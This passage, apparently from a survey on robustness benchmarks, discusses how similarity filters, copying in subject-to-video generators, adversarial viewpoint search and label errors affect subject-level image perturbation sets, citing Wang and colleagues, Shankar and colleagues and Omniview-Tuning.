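Meeting one of the first two requirements makes it harder to meet the other. The generator of Dunn and colleagues can make large changes, but some of these change the subject. A mountain with a different outline is a different mountain, and a Pomeranian with fur of another colour is probably a different dog. The person who checked the pictures judged only whether they still showed the right class. By contrast, Shankar and colleagues had reviewers make sure that every frame looked like the original, which removed many of the changes that a subject-level set should include.

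*Beyond Copy-Paste* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against relying on a similarity filter when a generator makes large changes to an image. Such a filter discards any result that is not similar enough to the original. The paper tests seven models that generate a video of a subject from reference photographs. Researchers usually score these videos by their similarity to the references, so a model can score well by reproducing the subject from the same angle and in the same pose.

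Wang and colleagues instead compared the output with images of the subject that the models had not received as references. In one test, the models had to fill in the hidden parts of 100 scanned objects as the camera moved to a new viewpoint. In another, they had to restore very noisy product videos using product photos taken in other settings. The researchers repeated both tests with references taken from the target itself, so that copying would help. They call the resulting improvement the "copying gain".

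The usual similarity score had a correlation of 0.91 with the copying gain. VACE-14B had the best score on this measure (0.739) and Phantom-14B the worst (0.633), but Phantom-14B came first in both tests when the references differed from the target. In 2,000 comparisons, people's preferences agreed well with the rankings from the new tests (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.91) but hardly at all with the usual ranking (0.14).

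The correlation comes from only seven models, and Wang and colleagues note that copying is sometimes correct and does not explain every high score. Still, a filter based on similarity to one photograph would tend to keep near-copies and discard good images from new angles. A measure built for identity, such as ID-Sim, may not solve this, because the usual ranking was still strongly related to the copying gain (0.84) when the researchers used ID-Sim to measure that gain. A better check would compare each generated image with a real photograph of the subject from the same angle, which requires several photographs of every subject.

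The source of the training pairs may matter too. Phantom was trained on references and targets from different videos of the same subject, while VACE was trained on references taken from the target clip. Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the difference in how closely the two models copy their references, although the models also differ in other ways. If they are right, a perturbation set should be learned from pairs of images taken on separate occasions.

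Training on the worst images found by a search worked better than training on images drawn at random from the same set, adding 26 points for ResNet-50 on the worst camera positions and 12 points on the worst corruptions at the larger radius. Both tests used the same kind of search as the training, so they do not rule out bad cases that the search always misses. Using several clusters of camera positions made little difference. ResNet-50 reached 58.8% on the worst views with one cluster and 59.6% with 15.

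How easily the search can exploit flaws in a set of images depends largely on what it can change. A search over six camera settings cannot add noise to individual pixels, so it has few ways to exploit a flaw except through errors in the reconstruction. A generator has far more internal values to search over, and Dunn and colleagues note that changes of equal size can look very different to people. If ID-Sim or NearID decided which images belonged to the set, the search could also exploit that measure's errors. It seems safer to restrict the search to a few meaningful settings and use the measure only to check the results.

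The last requirement can fail even when every image shows the right subject, because every image in the set keeps the original label. A set that followed one insect through its life would label the butterfly "caterpillar", and a long enough video of a dog may continue after the dog has left the frame. A photo of a street sign taken from directly behind doesn't show what is on the front. Labels can also be incomplete when the picture contains other objects. For this reason, Shankar and colleagues had to correct the labels of 41% of the original frames they kept in one of their collections.

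*Omniview-Tuning* had a similar problem with captions. When a captioning model described one object from several sides, it sometimes named different objects, for example calling a couch a bed. Ruan and colleagues therefore included the true category in the instructions for every caption. This makes the captions consistent, but they also name the category in views where nobody could recognise the object. Labelling images by individual subject would solve the butterfly problem, but would not help when a view hides the subject's only distinguishing mark.

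None of the training methods described here uses a subject-level measure such as NearID or ID-Sim to define its set. *Omniview-Tuning* comes closest to subject-level training. It pulls together embeddings of images that are known to show the same object because they come from the same 3D model or video. This is more reliable than using a similarity score, but it limits training to objects that someone has modelled or filmed. Pulling views together also does not teach an encoder to distinguish different objects that look alike, and captions that mainly name the category help little with this.
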